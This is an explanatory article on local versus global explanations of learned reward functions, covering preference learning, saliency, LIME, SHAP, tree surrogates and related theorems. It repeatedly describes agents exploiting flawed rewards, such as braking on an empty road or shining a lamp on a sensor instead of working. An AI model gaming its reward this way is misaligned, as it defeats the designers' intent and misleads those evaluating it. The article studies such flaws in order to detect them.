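# Local versus global explanations of learned reward functions

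## Learned reward functions and the two kinds of explanation

A learned reward function, usually a neural network, takes in a situation or a stretch of behaviour and returns a number for how good it is. Developers fit it to evidence of what people want, then train an agent to maximise the total reward it assigns. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent moves through states by choosing actions, receives a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its total reward. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. A programmer would have to compute the reward from a robot's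 sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that no one wanted.

Learning a reward function from data avoids having to write one by hand, but nobody can read the resulting function, so researchers have to find out indirectly what it rewards. This is also true of reward models, the learned reward functions that score a language model's responses. A local explanation accounts for the reward at one input and others close to it, for example by identifying the patch of pixels that gave a frame a high score. A global explanation is a single account, such as a small decision tree or a formula, meant to hold for every input that matters. The literature is young. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed that their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply neural-network interpretability to reward functions. Four years later, Wehner, Oliehoek and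 Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, still knew of no other attempt to interpret deep learned rewards.

### Fitting a reward to human judgements

The commonest evidence is a comparison. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or gives up on the pair. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the clips and $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward network's output on a state and an action. The network turns into a predictor of the person's choice by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for scoring things from paired comparisons:

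$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

If the rewards in the first clip sum to 3 and those in the second to 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is about 0.88. Equal sums give 0.5. Chess players will recognise the arrangement, since a gap in Elo points converts into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training then adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons,

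$$\mathcal L=-\sum \left[\,y\log \hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-y)\log \hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, a person who agrees with the prediction adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who disagrees adds 2.13, so confident mistakes pull hardest on the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still sets out this formula and this loss as the standard framework.

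The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step has no effect when the clips are the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the network's outputs to a mean of zero and fix their spread before any agent trains on them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also treat the scale as arbitrary in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), where they chose a standard deviation of 0.05 because it worked.

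Demonstrations are the other main source. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many rewards qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Practical methods therefore assume more about the expert, for instance that better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Wehner and colleagues use, trains the reward function to score the expert above the current policy, while training the policy to close the gap. In some experiments, researchers use no human input and fit the network directly to numerical labels from a known true reward, which is the reward the designers intend.

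### Training on the learned reward, and exploiting it

Once $\hat r$ exists, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy with $\hat r$ in place of the score. In preference learning, the two stages usually run in a loop. A training algorithm updates the policy to raise its predicted reward, people compare new clips of its behaviour, and their comparisons refine $\hat r$. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the loop as starting from a policy that acts at random, so the first comparisons cover only the states that random behaviour reaches.

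A policy exploits a learned reward function when it earns high learned reward through behaviour that the true reward function does not reward. Michaud and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on imitation, in which a system learns the reward for driving by watching people drive. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the system comes to assign positive reward to braking while the indicator is on. This reward looks right on every recorded drive, because the drivers braked for good reason and the light came on each time. But the light is a result of braking, not a reason for it. An agent trained on this reward could collect it on an empty road by pressing the brake pedal, since that turns on the light and so meets the condition for reward.

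Fresh comparisons are one defence. Christiano and colleagues report that gathering them during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, and a person would presumably mark down clips of a car braking at nothing. But this works only after the policy has found the flaw. Watching the finished agent is also a limited check because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, an observer often cannot tell whether bad behaviour comes from a wrong reward or from a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good one.

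Their case for examining the reward function directly rests partly on a conjecture that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy that pursues it, just as a visitor driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns. They expect this gap to widen as agents grow more capable, because human aims should stay about as complicated as they are now. The conjecture is reasonable for what people want but less convincing for what a network has learned, since a network may represent a simple aim in a complicated way.

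### Two regions, one definition

"Local" and "global" are loose words until someone fixes where an explanation has to be right. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, do so for networks that predict people's taste in recipes, and their definitions carry over to rewards unchanged. Let $f$ be the function to explain, on a space of inputs $X$. Let $\mathcal T$ be a class of simple candidate models, $L(T,f,A)$ the error that a model $T$ makes in imitating $f$ on a region $A$ of $X$, and $\Omega(T)$ the complexity of $T$, such as its number of rules or the depth of a tree. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

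$$L(T,f,A)\le \inf_{T'\in\mathcal T}L(T',f,A)+\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T)\le\kappa .$$

In words, $T$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best imitation in the class, and its complexity stays under a limit $\kappa$. For a global explanation, $A$ is the task-relevant set $X_{\text{rel}}$, such as all the inputs on which people intend to use $f$. For a local explanation at an input $x^*$, $A$ is the ball $B_r(x^*)=\{x: d(x,x^*)\le r\}$, where $d$ is a distance and $r$ is the radius. The two definitions differ only in $A$. If $r$ is large enough for the ball to contain all of $X_{\text{rel}}$, the local explanation becomes a global one.

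The definition compares $T$ only with other models in its class. If the class holds only trees with a single question, the best of them counts as an explanation however badly it imitates the network. A reader therefore also needs to know the explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the function's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Fossemò and colleagues estimate fidelity by checking, over a sample of pairs, whether the simple model and the network prefer the same item. This measures only order, so a simple model can score perfectly and still output rewards far from the network's. An agent that adds up rewards over many steps is sensitive to those differences.

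Both definitions also require someone to choose the inputs. For a local explanation, this means choosing $d$ and $r$. If $d$ compares frames pixel by pixel, a frame with the dashboard light on is very close to the same frame with the light off and far from a frame of the same road at dusk, though a driver would consider the dusk frame more similar. For a global explanation, it means choosing $X_{\text{rel}}$, which is awkward for a reward function because the policy determines which states the function will have to score. The relevant set could be the states in the demonstrations, the states a random policy reaches, or the states the fully trained policy will reach. Exploitation happens in the last of these sets, which nobody has before training.

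A theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) supports this worry. The paper defines the distance between a function and a class of simple models as the worst error, over all inputs, of the best model in the class. It proves that however accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood of an input, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least that distance. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and draws a neighbourhood that includes it. An agent might never reach that input, so the theorem is a reason to state which neighbourhood an explanation covers, but it doesn't prove that a given explanation will mislead. If the function is itself one of the simple models, the distance is zero and the theorem no longer implies any error.

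### Six tools

The brake-light reward can illustrate how each tool works. Suppose the network's input is the position of the brake pedal and a camera frame showing the road and the dashboard.

Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input entry, $\partial R/\partial x_i$, and displays the magnitudes as an image. Bright pixels are those where a slight change would move the reward most, but the gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. If the network's output has levelled off once the light is clearly on, the gradient there can be close to zero even though switching the light off would eliminate the reward.

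An occlusion map measures the effect of bigger changes. The analyst blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again, and records $|R(x)-R(x^{\text{blur}}_i)|$ for patch $i$. Repeating this for each patch produces a heat map. Michaud and colleagues recommend it where the features that matter are blocks of pixels, such as a ball in a game, because a network may ignore a change to any single pixel. Blurring mostly removes information about exact position. A lit indicator still appears as a glow after blurring, so the map may understate its importance.

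LIME fits a small linear model around one input. It divides the input into parts (the light, the car ahead, the lane markings, the pedal), switches random subsets of them off, and records the network's reward for each altered copy. With $\xi_j$ a list of ones and zeros for the parts kept and removed in copy $j$, it then solves

$$\min_w \sum_j \pi(\xi_j)\,\bigl(R(x_0\odot\xi_j)-w^{\top}\xi_j\bigr)^2+\Omega(w),$$

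where $x_0\odot\xi_j$ is the altered copy, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises long lists of weights. The explanation is $w$, one number per part. Han and colleagues caution that the LIME implementations they knew of did not hold back any altered copies for checking, so the weights could overfit to a small sample.

With a counterfactual edit, the analyst makes one change and compares the rewards before and after. For example, the analyst can paint out the indicator, leave the pedal pressed, and see whether the reward collapses. Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to form a hypothesis and edits to test it, which takes more work but is more conclusive. An edited frame may show something that could never occur, such as a pressed brake with a dark indicator in a working car. Wehner and colleagues therefore edit whole stretches of behaviour.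 Their explanations pair an original trajectory with another that starts in the same state but follows different actions, and give the average reward of each. In their example, a car earns +4 for driving straight and +2 for a path that swerves. A reader would guess that the function penalises either swerving or closeness to the other lane, and would need another pair to tell which.

A decision-tree surrogate covers many inputs at once. The analyst collects a set of inputs, computes the network's reward for each, and fits a tree to predict those rewards. Each node splits the inputs on one feature, such as whether the indicator is on, chosen because it best separates high rewards from low. Each leaf returns the average reward of the inputs that reach it. The brake-light case shows how much the explanation depends on which inputs are collected. In recorded drives, the drivers brake when there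 is an obstacle, so splitting on the obstacle divides the frames exactly as splitting on the indicator does. A tree that splits on the obstacle has perfect fidelity on those recordings but misdescribes the network. One batch of frames from an empty road with the brake pressed would reveal the error.

A symbolic formula can imitate the network in the same way. A program searches through expressions built from named quantities and a few operations for a short one whose values match the network's. It might return something like "speed minus twice the distance from the lane's centre". Rules can also imitate the network. Fossemò and colleagues take a trained network's predictions as labels and pass them to ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples and returns a list of weighted conditions. Each item's total is the sum of the weights of the conditions it meets, and the item with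 the lower total is preferred.

Michaud and colleagues distrust surrogates because a network may have faults that the simplified copy leaves out. The objection is fair, but it also applies to saliency maps, which simplify the network too, though over a much smaller region than trees and formulas do. Han and colleagues show that plain gradients, occlusion and LIME all amount to fitting a linear model near one input, and that they differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

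A reward tree can look identical to a tree surrogate, but the two play different roles in training. A surrogate approximates a reward network. The policy trains on the network's outputs, so any mismatch between the tree and the network is an error in the explanation. Developers fit a reward tree directly to people's comparisons, and the policy trains on the values its leaves return. The tree therefore matches the learned reward exactly on every input, including inputs nobody thought to collect. It may still differ from the true reward. A reward tree that splits on the indicator would be perfectly legible, but an agent could exploit it just as easily.

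### Changes to a reward that leave the best policy alone

All six tools track the reward's output, but what ultimately matters is how an agent acts on it, and very different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, $G=\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) established which changes to $R$ preserve the optimal policies.

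Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is safe, since it multiplies every return by the same amount. So is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and sets

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is high near the destination, the car now gains reward as it makes progress and loses it when it reverses. Over a whole journey, the shaping terms cancel to leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy because the starting state $s_0$ is fixed. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* derive the same result state by state, showing that shaping lowers the value of every action available in $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change outside these families can make the agent's policy worse in some environment.

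Adding a constant $k$ to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy if the task never ends, because it is equivalent to potential shaping with $\Phi=-k/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This equivalence fails if the task has an end, because a potential has to be zero in a terminal state. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that a large enough bonus per step then teaches the agent to delay the ending, while a large enough penalty teaches it to finish as fast as it can. For example, if one route earns 10 in three steps and another earns 8 in twenty, adding 1 per step changes their undiscounted totals to 13 and 28, so the longer route now ranks higher.

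For a single known environment the safe set is larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{S'}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\bigr]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. This leaves a great deal of freedom to alter the rewards of bad actions, provided that they stay bad. The freedom is good only for that environment. Skalse and colleagues also show that two rewards which agree on average over the possible next states in one environment can differ without limit in another, wherever the transitions there are different.

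The size of a change in output is a poor guide to its importance. Michaud and colleagues observe that multiplying all rewards by a large number has no effect on behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially. Shaping is harder to spot. Two networks that differ only by a potential will produce different saliency maps and different trees, so a strong response to the distance from the destination may come entirely from $\Phi$, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. However, real training seldom reaches the optimum, and a change that preserves it can still speed up or derail learning. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues rescale their learned rewards because deep reinforcement learning is so sensitive to scale.

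Human judgements remove only some of this freedom. According to Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between whole trajectories, even in unlimited number, cannot distinguish rewards that differ by a potential with the same value in all starting states. Comparisons between fragments of every length would determine the reward on all possible transitions if people made mistakes at exactly the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Clips of one fixed length are not enough, because a constant added to the reward cancels out of every comparison. The normalisation step then sets the constant that the agent trains on, and in a task that ends, this constant can determine whether the agent finishes quickly or delays.

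## Why local and global explanations disagree: two rewards worked by hand

A local and a global explanation of the same reward can contradict each other even when each is accurate on the inputs it covers. This is hard to see in a reward network, because there is no readable formula to check the explanations against. The two rewards below are constructed examples, each with two inputs and a formula short enough to work through by hand.

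### The lamp reward

Suppose an agent has a job to do. Let $p$ be the share of the work it has done and $s$ the brightness that a sensor in the room reports, both running from 0 to 1. The true reward is $p$. The learned reward is

$$R(p,s)=p+20\max(0,\,s-0.9).$$

In the training states, $s$ never goes above 0.8, so the second term is zero and the learned reward equals the true one. An agent that finishes the work in ordinary light ($p=1$, $s=0.5$) earns 1. An agent that does no work and shines a lamp on the sensor ($p=0$, $s=1$) earns $20\times0.1=2$. An agent with time for only one of these will learn to use the lamp.

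The gradient of $R$ is $(1,0)$ wherever $s$ is below 0.9, which includes every training state. At $s=0.95$ it is $(1,20)$. A saliency map of a training state therefore correctly shows only work, and more maps of training states would not reveal the effect of $s$. $R$ and $p$ are the same function on those states, so any method that queries only them, local or global, must return the same explanation for both.

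Now fit a linear model around the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, moving both inputs at random by up to $w$ in either direction and weighting all the altered copies equally. Write $h(s)$ for the brightness term. Because $R$ is a sum of a part in $p$ and a part in $s$, and the two inputs move independently, least squares gives $s$ a weight of $\mathrm{Cov}(s,h)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. With $w=0.3$, brightness stays between 0.2 and 0.8, $h$ is always zero, and so is the weight. With $w=0.5$, the copies fill the whole square. The mean of $h$ is then 0.1 and the mean of $s\,h$ is 0.0967, so the weight is

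$$\frac{0.0967-0.5\times0.1}{1/12}\approx0.56.$$

The wider fit does include brightness, but a reader who trusted it would still miss the exploit. The fitted formula is $0.6+(p-0.5)+0.56\,(s-0.5)$, which predicts 1.1 for honest work and 0.38 for the lamp, while the actual rewards are 1 and 2. A straight line has to spread the steep rise above a brightness of 0.9 over the full range, so the lamp looks like a poor strategy.

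A tree fitted to the training states never uses $s$, since $s$ predicts nothing there. On the whole square the result is different. A tree learner picks the split that most reduces the variance of the reward within the two groups. The best split on $p$ is at 0.5 and reduces the variance by 0.0625. A split on $s$ that puts a share $c\le0.1$ of the square on the bright side reduces it by

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,(1.9-10c)^2,$$

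which peaks at about 0.109 when $c$ is about 0.066. The tree therefore asks about brightness first, with a threshold near 0.93. The average reward is 1.84 above the threshold and 0.51 below it, so a reader sees at once that something odd happens in bright light.

That success depends on the share of bright states in the analyst's sample. Bright states make up a tenth of the square. If they made up a twentieth of the sample, the best split on $s$ would gain 0.057, and the tree would split on $p$ first and on $s$ at the second level. If they made up a hundredth, the gain would fall to 0.012, less than the 0.016 from splitting on $p$ a second time, and a tree limited to two levels would leave out brightness.

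Overall fidelity would do little to reveal where an explanation fails. The crudest explanation, "the reward is the work done", orders about 92% of pairs of states as $R$ does when the pairs are drawn at random from the whole square. In 81% of pairs neither state is bright, so the two orders match automatically, and they match in more than half of the rest. The errors all involve bright states, which a trained agent would seek out.

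### The steering reward

Let $x$ be a steering command, uniform between $-1$ (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and let $z$ be the side on which the target lies, $-1$ or 1 with equal chance. The reward is

$$R(x,z)=x\,z,$$

which pays the agent for turning towards the target. Nothing is wrong with this reward, and still its local and global explanations clash.

The slope in $x$ equals $z$, so its size is 1 at every input. Flipping $z$ changes the reward by $2|x|$. Steering therefore matters in every local explanation, and the target's side matters in most of them. But the slope is $+1$ for half of the inputs and $-1$ for the other half, so its average is zero. A linear fit over all inputs gives both features a weight of zero.

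A greedy tree learner, which chooses one split at a time, does no better. Splitting on $z$ leaves an average reward of zero on each side, because $x$ averages zero whichever side the target is on. Splitting on $x$ at any threshold does the same, because $z$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or 1 at every steering angle. No first split therefore reduces the reward's variance of ⅓, and a learner that stops when no split helps returns a single leaf that predicts a reward of 0. In a finite sample, chance imbalances would slightly favour some split, so the first split would be arbitrary.

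A good small tree exists. If it splits first on which side the target is on and then on whether $x$ is positive, its four leaves have averages of 0.5 or $-0.5$, which removes three quarters of the variance. The search misses this tree because it discards a split that helps only when followed by a second one.

### Sorting the disagreements by cause

The steering reward shows *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. Methods that assess each input separately over the whole range cannot detect this, even with a larger sample. Grouping the inputs reveals it. If the analyst collects the slopes separately for targets on the left and on the right, the slopes within each group agree perfectly, which shows that the disagreement comes from the reward itself.

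Averaging can hide an effect even where there is no interaction. The reward $|x|$ has only one input, yet its slope averages zero over the same range. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes reveals the effect but not its direction. Two global summaries of the same reward over the same inputs can also disagree. For the lamp reward, the average slope in $s$ over the whole square is 2, but the linear fit gives 0.56 because it matches the reward's values rather than its slopes.

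The trees fitted to the lamp reward differ because of the *choice of inputs*. The tree that omits brightness is faithful to the training states, and the tree that starts with brightness is faithful to the square. A subtler form of this problem occurs when two inputs move together, as the obstacle and the brake light did in the recorded drives, because two networks trained on the same data could then rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. The proof, a four-line contradiction checked by computer, assumes only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rely on different features.

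The two linear fits around $(0.5,0.5)$ disagree because they use neighbourhoods of different widths, even though both are local explanations of the same kind. The weight on brightness is 0 for widths up to 0.4, then 0.18 at 0.45 and 0.56 at 0.5.

### Local methods as approximations over different neighbourhoods

Besides width, the linear fits that Han and colleagues find behind eight popular local methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match the function's slopes or its values. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, add Gaussian noise and match slopes. Integrated gradients scales the input down towards a baseline, usually zero, and matches slopes along the way. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP switch inputs on and off and match values. SHAP credits each input with its average contribution as the inputs are revealed in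 random order.

These choices produce very different numbers at a single input. One example is the lamp reward at $p=1$, $s=0.95$, where the agent has done the work and the light is bright. The reward there is 2.

| Method | What it measures | Credit to work | Credit to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 1 | 20 |
| Gradient times input | The same, multiplied by the input's value | 1 | 19 |
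| Occlusion | Loss when the input drops to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Share of the rise from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with the whole square | Share of the rise above the average reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every row is correct. Brightness is twenty times as important as work if importance means the effect of a slight change, and exactly as important if it means the effect of removal. SmoothGrad can also differ from the plain gradient near the edge of the bright region. At $s=0.8$ the gradient in $s$ is 0, but averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 3.2, assuming the formula also holds for $s>1$.

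Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by testing whether each one returns the weights of a linear function. For continuous inputs, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do, while integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the value of its input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add continuous noise for continuous inputs, and methods that switch inputs on or off for binary ones.

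The test is reasonable, but the paper's own experiments show that the winning method depends on how the features are altered. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and others to predict whether borrowers would pay on time. They then altered the features that each method had marked as unimportant, to see which method's choices changed the output least. When they set those features to zero, the on-off methods and integrated gradients did best. When they added Gaussian noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

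Life expectancy and reward are both numbers, so these findings apply directly to rewards. They also suggest that the right neighbourhood for a reward is the set of changes an agent can bring about. With a lamp, an agent can raise $s$ from 0.5 to 1 in one action. A neighbourhood of small perturbations excludes that change, however carefully the analyst fits the linear model within it.

People who use these tools routinely run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly considered two explanations to disagree when they named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs.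 All but one said that the raw importance values of different methods were not comparable. The researchers then tested six methods on four datasets and confirmed that disagreement was common. In a separate online study, they asked 24 data scientists how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

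Ignoring raw values makes sense when comparing LIME with SHAP, but it is a bigger problem for rewards than for loan decisions. Whether an agent abandons its work depends on whether the lamp's reward is 2 or 0.5, and a ranked list of features looks the same in both cases.

### What attributions cannot establish

Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients owe much of their appeal to two formal properties. Let $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ be the credit that a method gives to feature $j$ of input $x$, where $\mu$ is a baseline distribution of inputs for comparison. The method is *complete* if the credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline,

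$$\sum_j\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X),$$

and *linear* if, whenever $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties do not let a user tell how the function behaves near $x$.

In the lamp reward, with the whole square as the baseline, SHAP gives brightness a credit of $h(s)-0.1$, which is $-0.1$ at every training state. A small change in brightness has no effect on the reward at those states, but a reader would take the negative credit to mean that more light lowers it. Similarly, work gets a credit of $-0.2$ at $p=0.3$, although more work always raises the reward. Adding $s-0.5$ to the reward, or subtracting it, leaves the credit for brightness at $s=0.5$ unchanged at $-0.1$, but changes the local slope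 from 0 to $+1$ or $-1$. The same attribution therefore fits a reward that rises, falls or stays flat as brightness increases.

The theorem generalises this. Pick two candidate behaviours of $f$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ along one feature, say rising and falling. A user looks at the attribution and guesses which holds. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, in the worst case over all functions that have it, and the sensitivity the corresponding chance of detecting the second. For any complete and linear method and any rule for guessing,

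$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves equality. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, the proof constructs a function that has both. It does this by adjusting the function's outputs far from $x$ until the attribution equals the chosen value.

The theorem requires the baseline to put some weight outside the interval around $x$. It also requires the class of possible functions to be rich enough to follow either behaviour near $x$ and be piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks satisfy. Under these conditions, a user who has only the attribution can't rely on SHAP values to infer local behaviour in the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that a particular SHAP value misleads, and it doesn't apply to a user who knows that the reward is linear. It covers reward networks without modification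 because it is about real-valued functions.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials, they prove that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction a feature moved the output, and whether it moved it much. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on the three image datasets. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about blurring a whole patch, but they give some reason to doubt pixel-level saliency maps of rewards that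 take video frames as input.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Within a small enough neighbourhood, a gradient is a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But as the lamp reward shows, an exploit can lie well outside that neighbourhood. Dependence on a distant baseline, which is a weakness under the theorem, can then be an advantage. If the analyst runs integrated gradients on honest work with the lamp state $(0,1)$ as the baseline, work gets $+1$ and brightness gets $-2$. Those credits expose the exploit, but an analyst would choose that baseline only if they already suspected the lamp.

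Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then evaluating the function many times. They prove that enough random queries can settle whether a feature matters, provided there is a limit to how steeply the function can change. They estimate that one such test takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten features. For the lamp reward, each random brightness value drawn from the full range has a 0.1 probability of finding the bonus, so 29 queries find it 95% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is unworkable for raw pixels but practical for a few named quantities.

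Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a reader learns from an explanation beyond the function's value at the input. They start with all the functions the reader considers possible, keep those that match the observed value, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, which they measure by how well the set can fit random labels. If any differentiable function is possible, gradients are uninformative, because a function can have the required slope at one point whatever it does elsewhere. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses outputs from much of the input space.

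Background knowledge about the reward function can make local explanations informative. SHAP becomes informative for trees with a known limit on depth, given enough sample points. Gradients become informative if the reader knows a limit on the slope and a limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the lamp reward had such limits, and an analyst who knew them saw a slope of zero in $s$ at $s=0.8$. By $s=1$ the slope could have grown to at most $0.2\beta$, and the reward for brightness to at most $0.02\beta$. Any $\beta$ below 50 would therefore keep the reward for brightness below the reward of 1 for honest work. The actual reward has a sharp corner at 0.9, so no finite $\beta$ limits how fast its slope changes.

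Günther and colleagues also suggest adding the missing information to the explanation by reporting a radius within which the gradient provably stays stable. For the lamp reward at $(0.5,0.5)$ that radius would be 0.4, which tells the reader how far from that point the explanation holds. Their results on gradients and SHAP apply to real-valued outputs, including rewards. Their results on counterfactual explanations are for classifiers, where an edit has to flip a label, so they do not directly cover edits that raise or lower a reward.

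### The cost of a guarantee

Other work studies explanations that come with a guarantee and how much computation it takes to find them. A *sufficient reason* for a classifier's output is a set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability while the other features vary at random. The global version averages that probability over all inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) finds that the global version is much easier to compute than the local one.

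A simplified lamp reward shows where the difference comes from. Here $p$ is 0 or 1 and $s$ is 0.5 or 1, with each value equally likely, and a state is acceptable if its reward is at least 1, which happens when the work is done or the lamp is on. The state to explain has the lamp on and no work done, so it is acceptable. With no features fixed, a random state is acceptable with probability 0.75. Fixing $p=0$ lowers the probability to 0.5, and fixing $s=1$ as well raises it to 1. Adding one feature to a local explanation can therefore make it worse until a second is added, so an algorithm that judges one change at a time can make the wrong choice.

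Averaged over states, the probability that a state and its redrawn copy get the same verdict is 0.625 with no features fixed, 0.75 with either one fixed, and 1 with both. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers this average. An algorithm can therefore start with all the features and drop them one by one while the average stays above the target, ending with a set from which no more can be removed. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run. The same problem for a single state is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P equals NP. It is hard even for a single decision tree when the features vary independently.

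Finding the smallest set is harder. Bassan and colleagues show that, when features are independent, a greedy algorithm that adds features one at a time comes within a bounded factor of the smallest global explanation on a fixed dataset. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a bounded factor for local explanations, again unless P equals NP.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space, so an explanation tailored to it may miss the classifier's real logic. This objection is serious for rewards, because a dataset of training states would again produce the explanation that omits the lamp. They also point out that greedy selection does not look far enough ahead to detect interactions. For example, if we keep only the sign of the steering reward, fixing $x$ or $z$ alone leaves the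 chance of an unchanged sign at 0.5, the same as fixing nothing, while fixing both raises it to 1.

Their own algorithm queries the classifier on chosen inputs and breaks the classifier down into a sum of simple terms, each depending on a particular set of features, as Fourier analysis breaks a sound into frequencies. The sign of the steering reward has only one such term, which depends on the pair, so the search finds the pair directly. For independent, discrete features that can take at most $c$ values, the algorithm returns, with high probability, a set of at most $k$ features whose score is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features and in $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, which is already 1.7 million for $c=4$, $k=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. In tests on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy algorithm did, especially as $k$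 grew.

Both papers prove their results only for classifiers, but a reward function returns a number that almost always changes when an input changes. One way to apply the results to a reward function is to explain a preference, meaning which of two clips has the higher reward. A preference has two possible values, so a reward network applied to a pair of clips is a classifier. The explanation then covers the order of the rewards but not their size.

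The property that makes global explanations easier has an exact counterpart for numerical rewards. By the law of total variance, fixing one more feature can never increase the average variance that remains in the reward. Dropping features one by one should therefore also work for rewards, using remaining variance instead of changed verdicts, although neither paper proves running times for that case. For the lamp reward on the whole square, dropping brightness would leave a variance of 0.123 out of a total of 0.207, so any strict limit on remaining variance would keep brightness in the set. From the resulting list, "work, brightness", an analyst would learn that the light matters, but not that the bonus starts at 0.9 or that it is larger than the reward for the job.

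## Studies that explain the same function both ways

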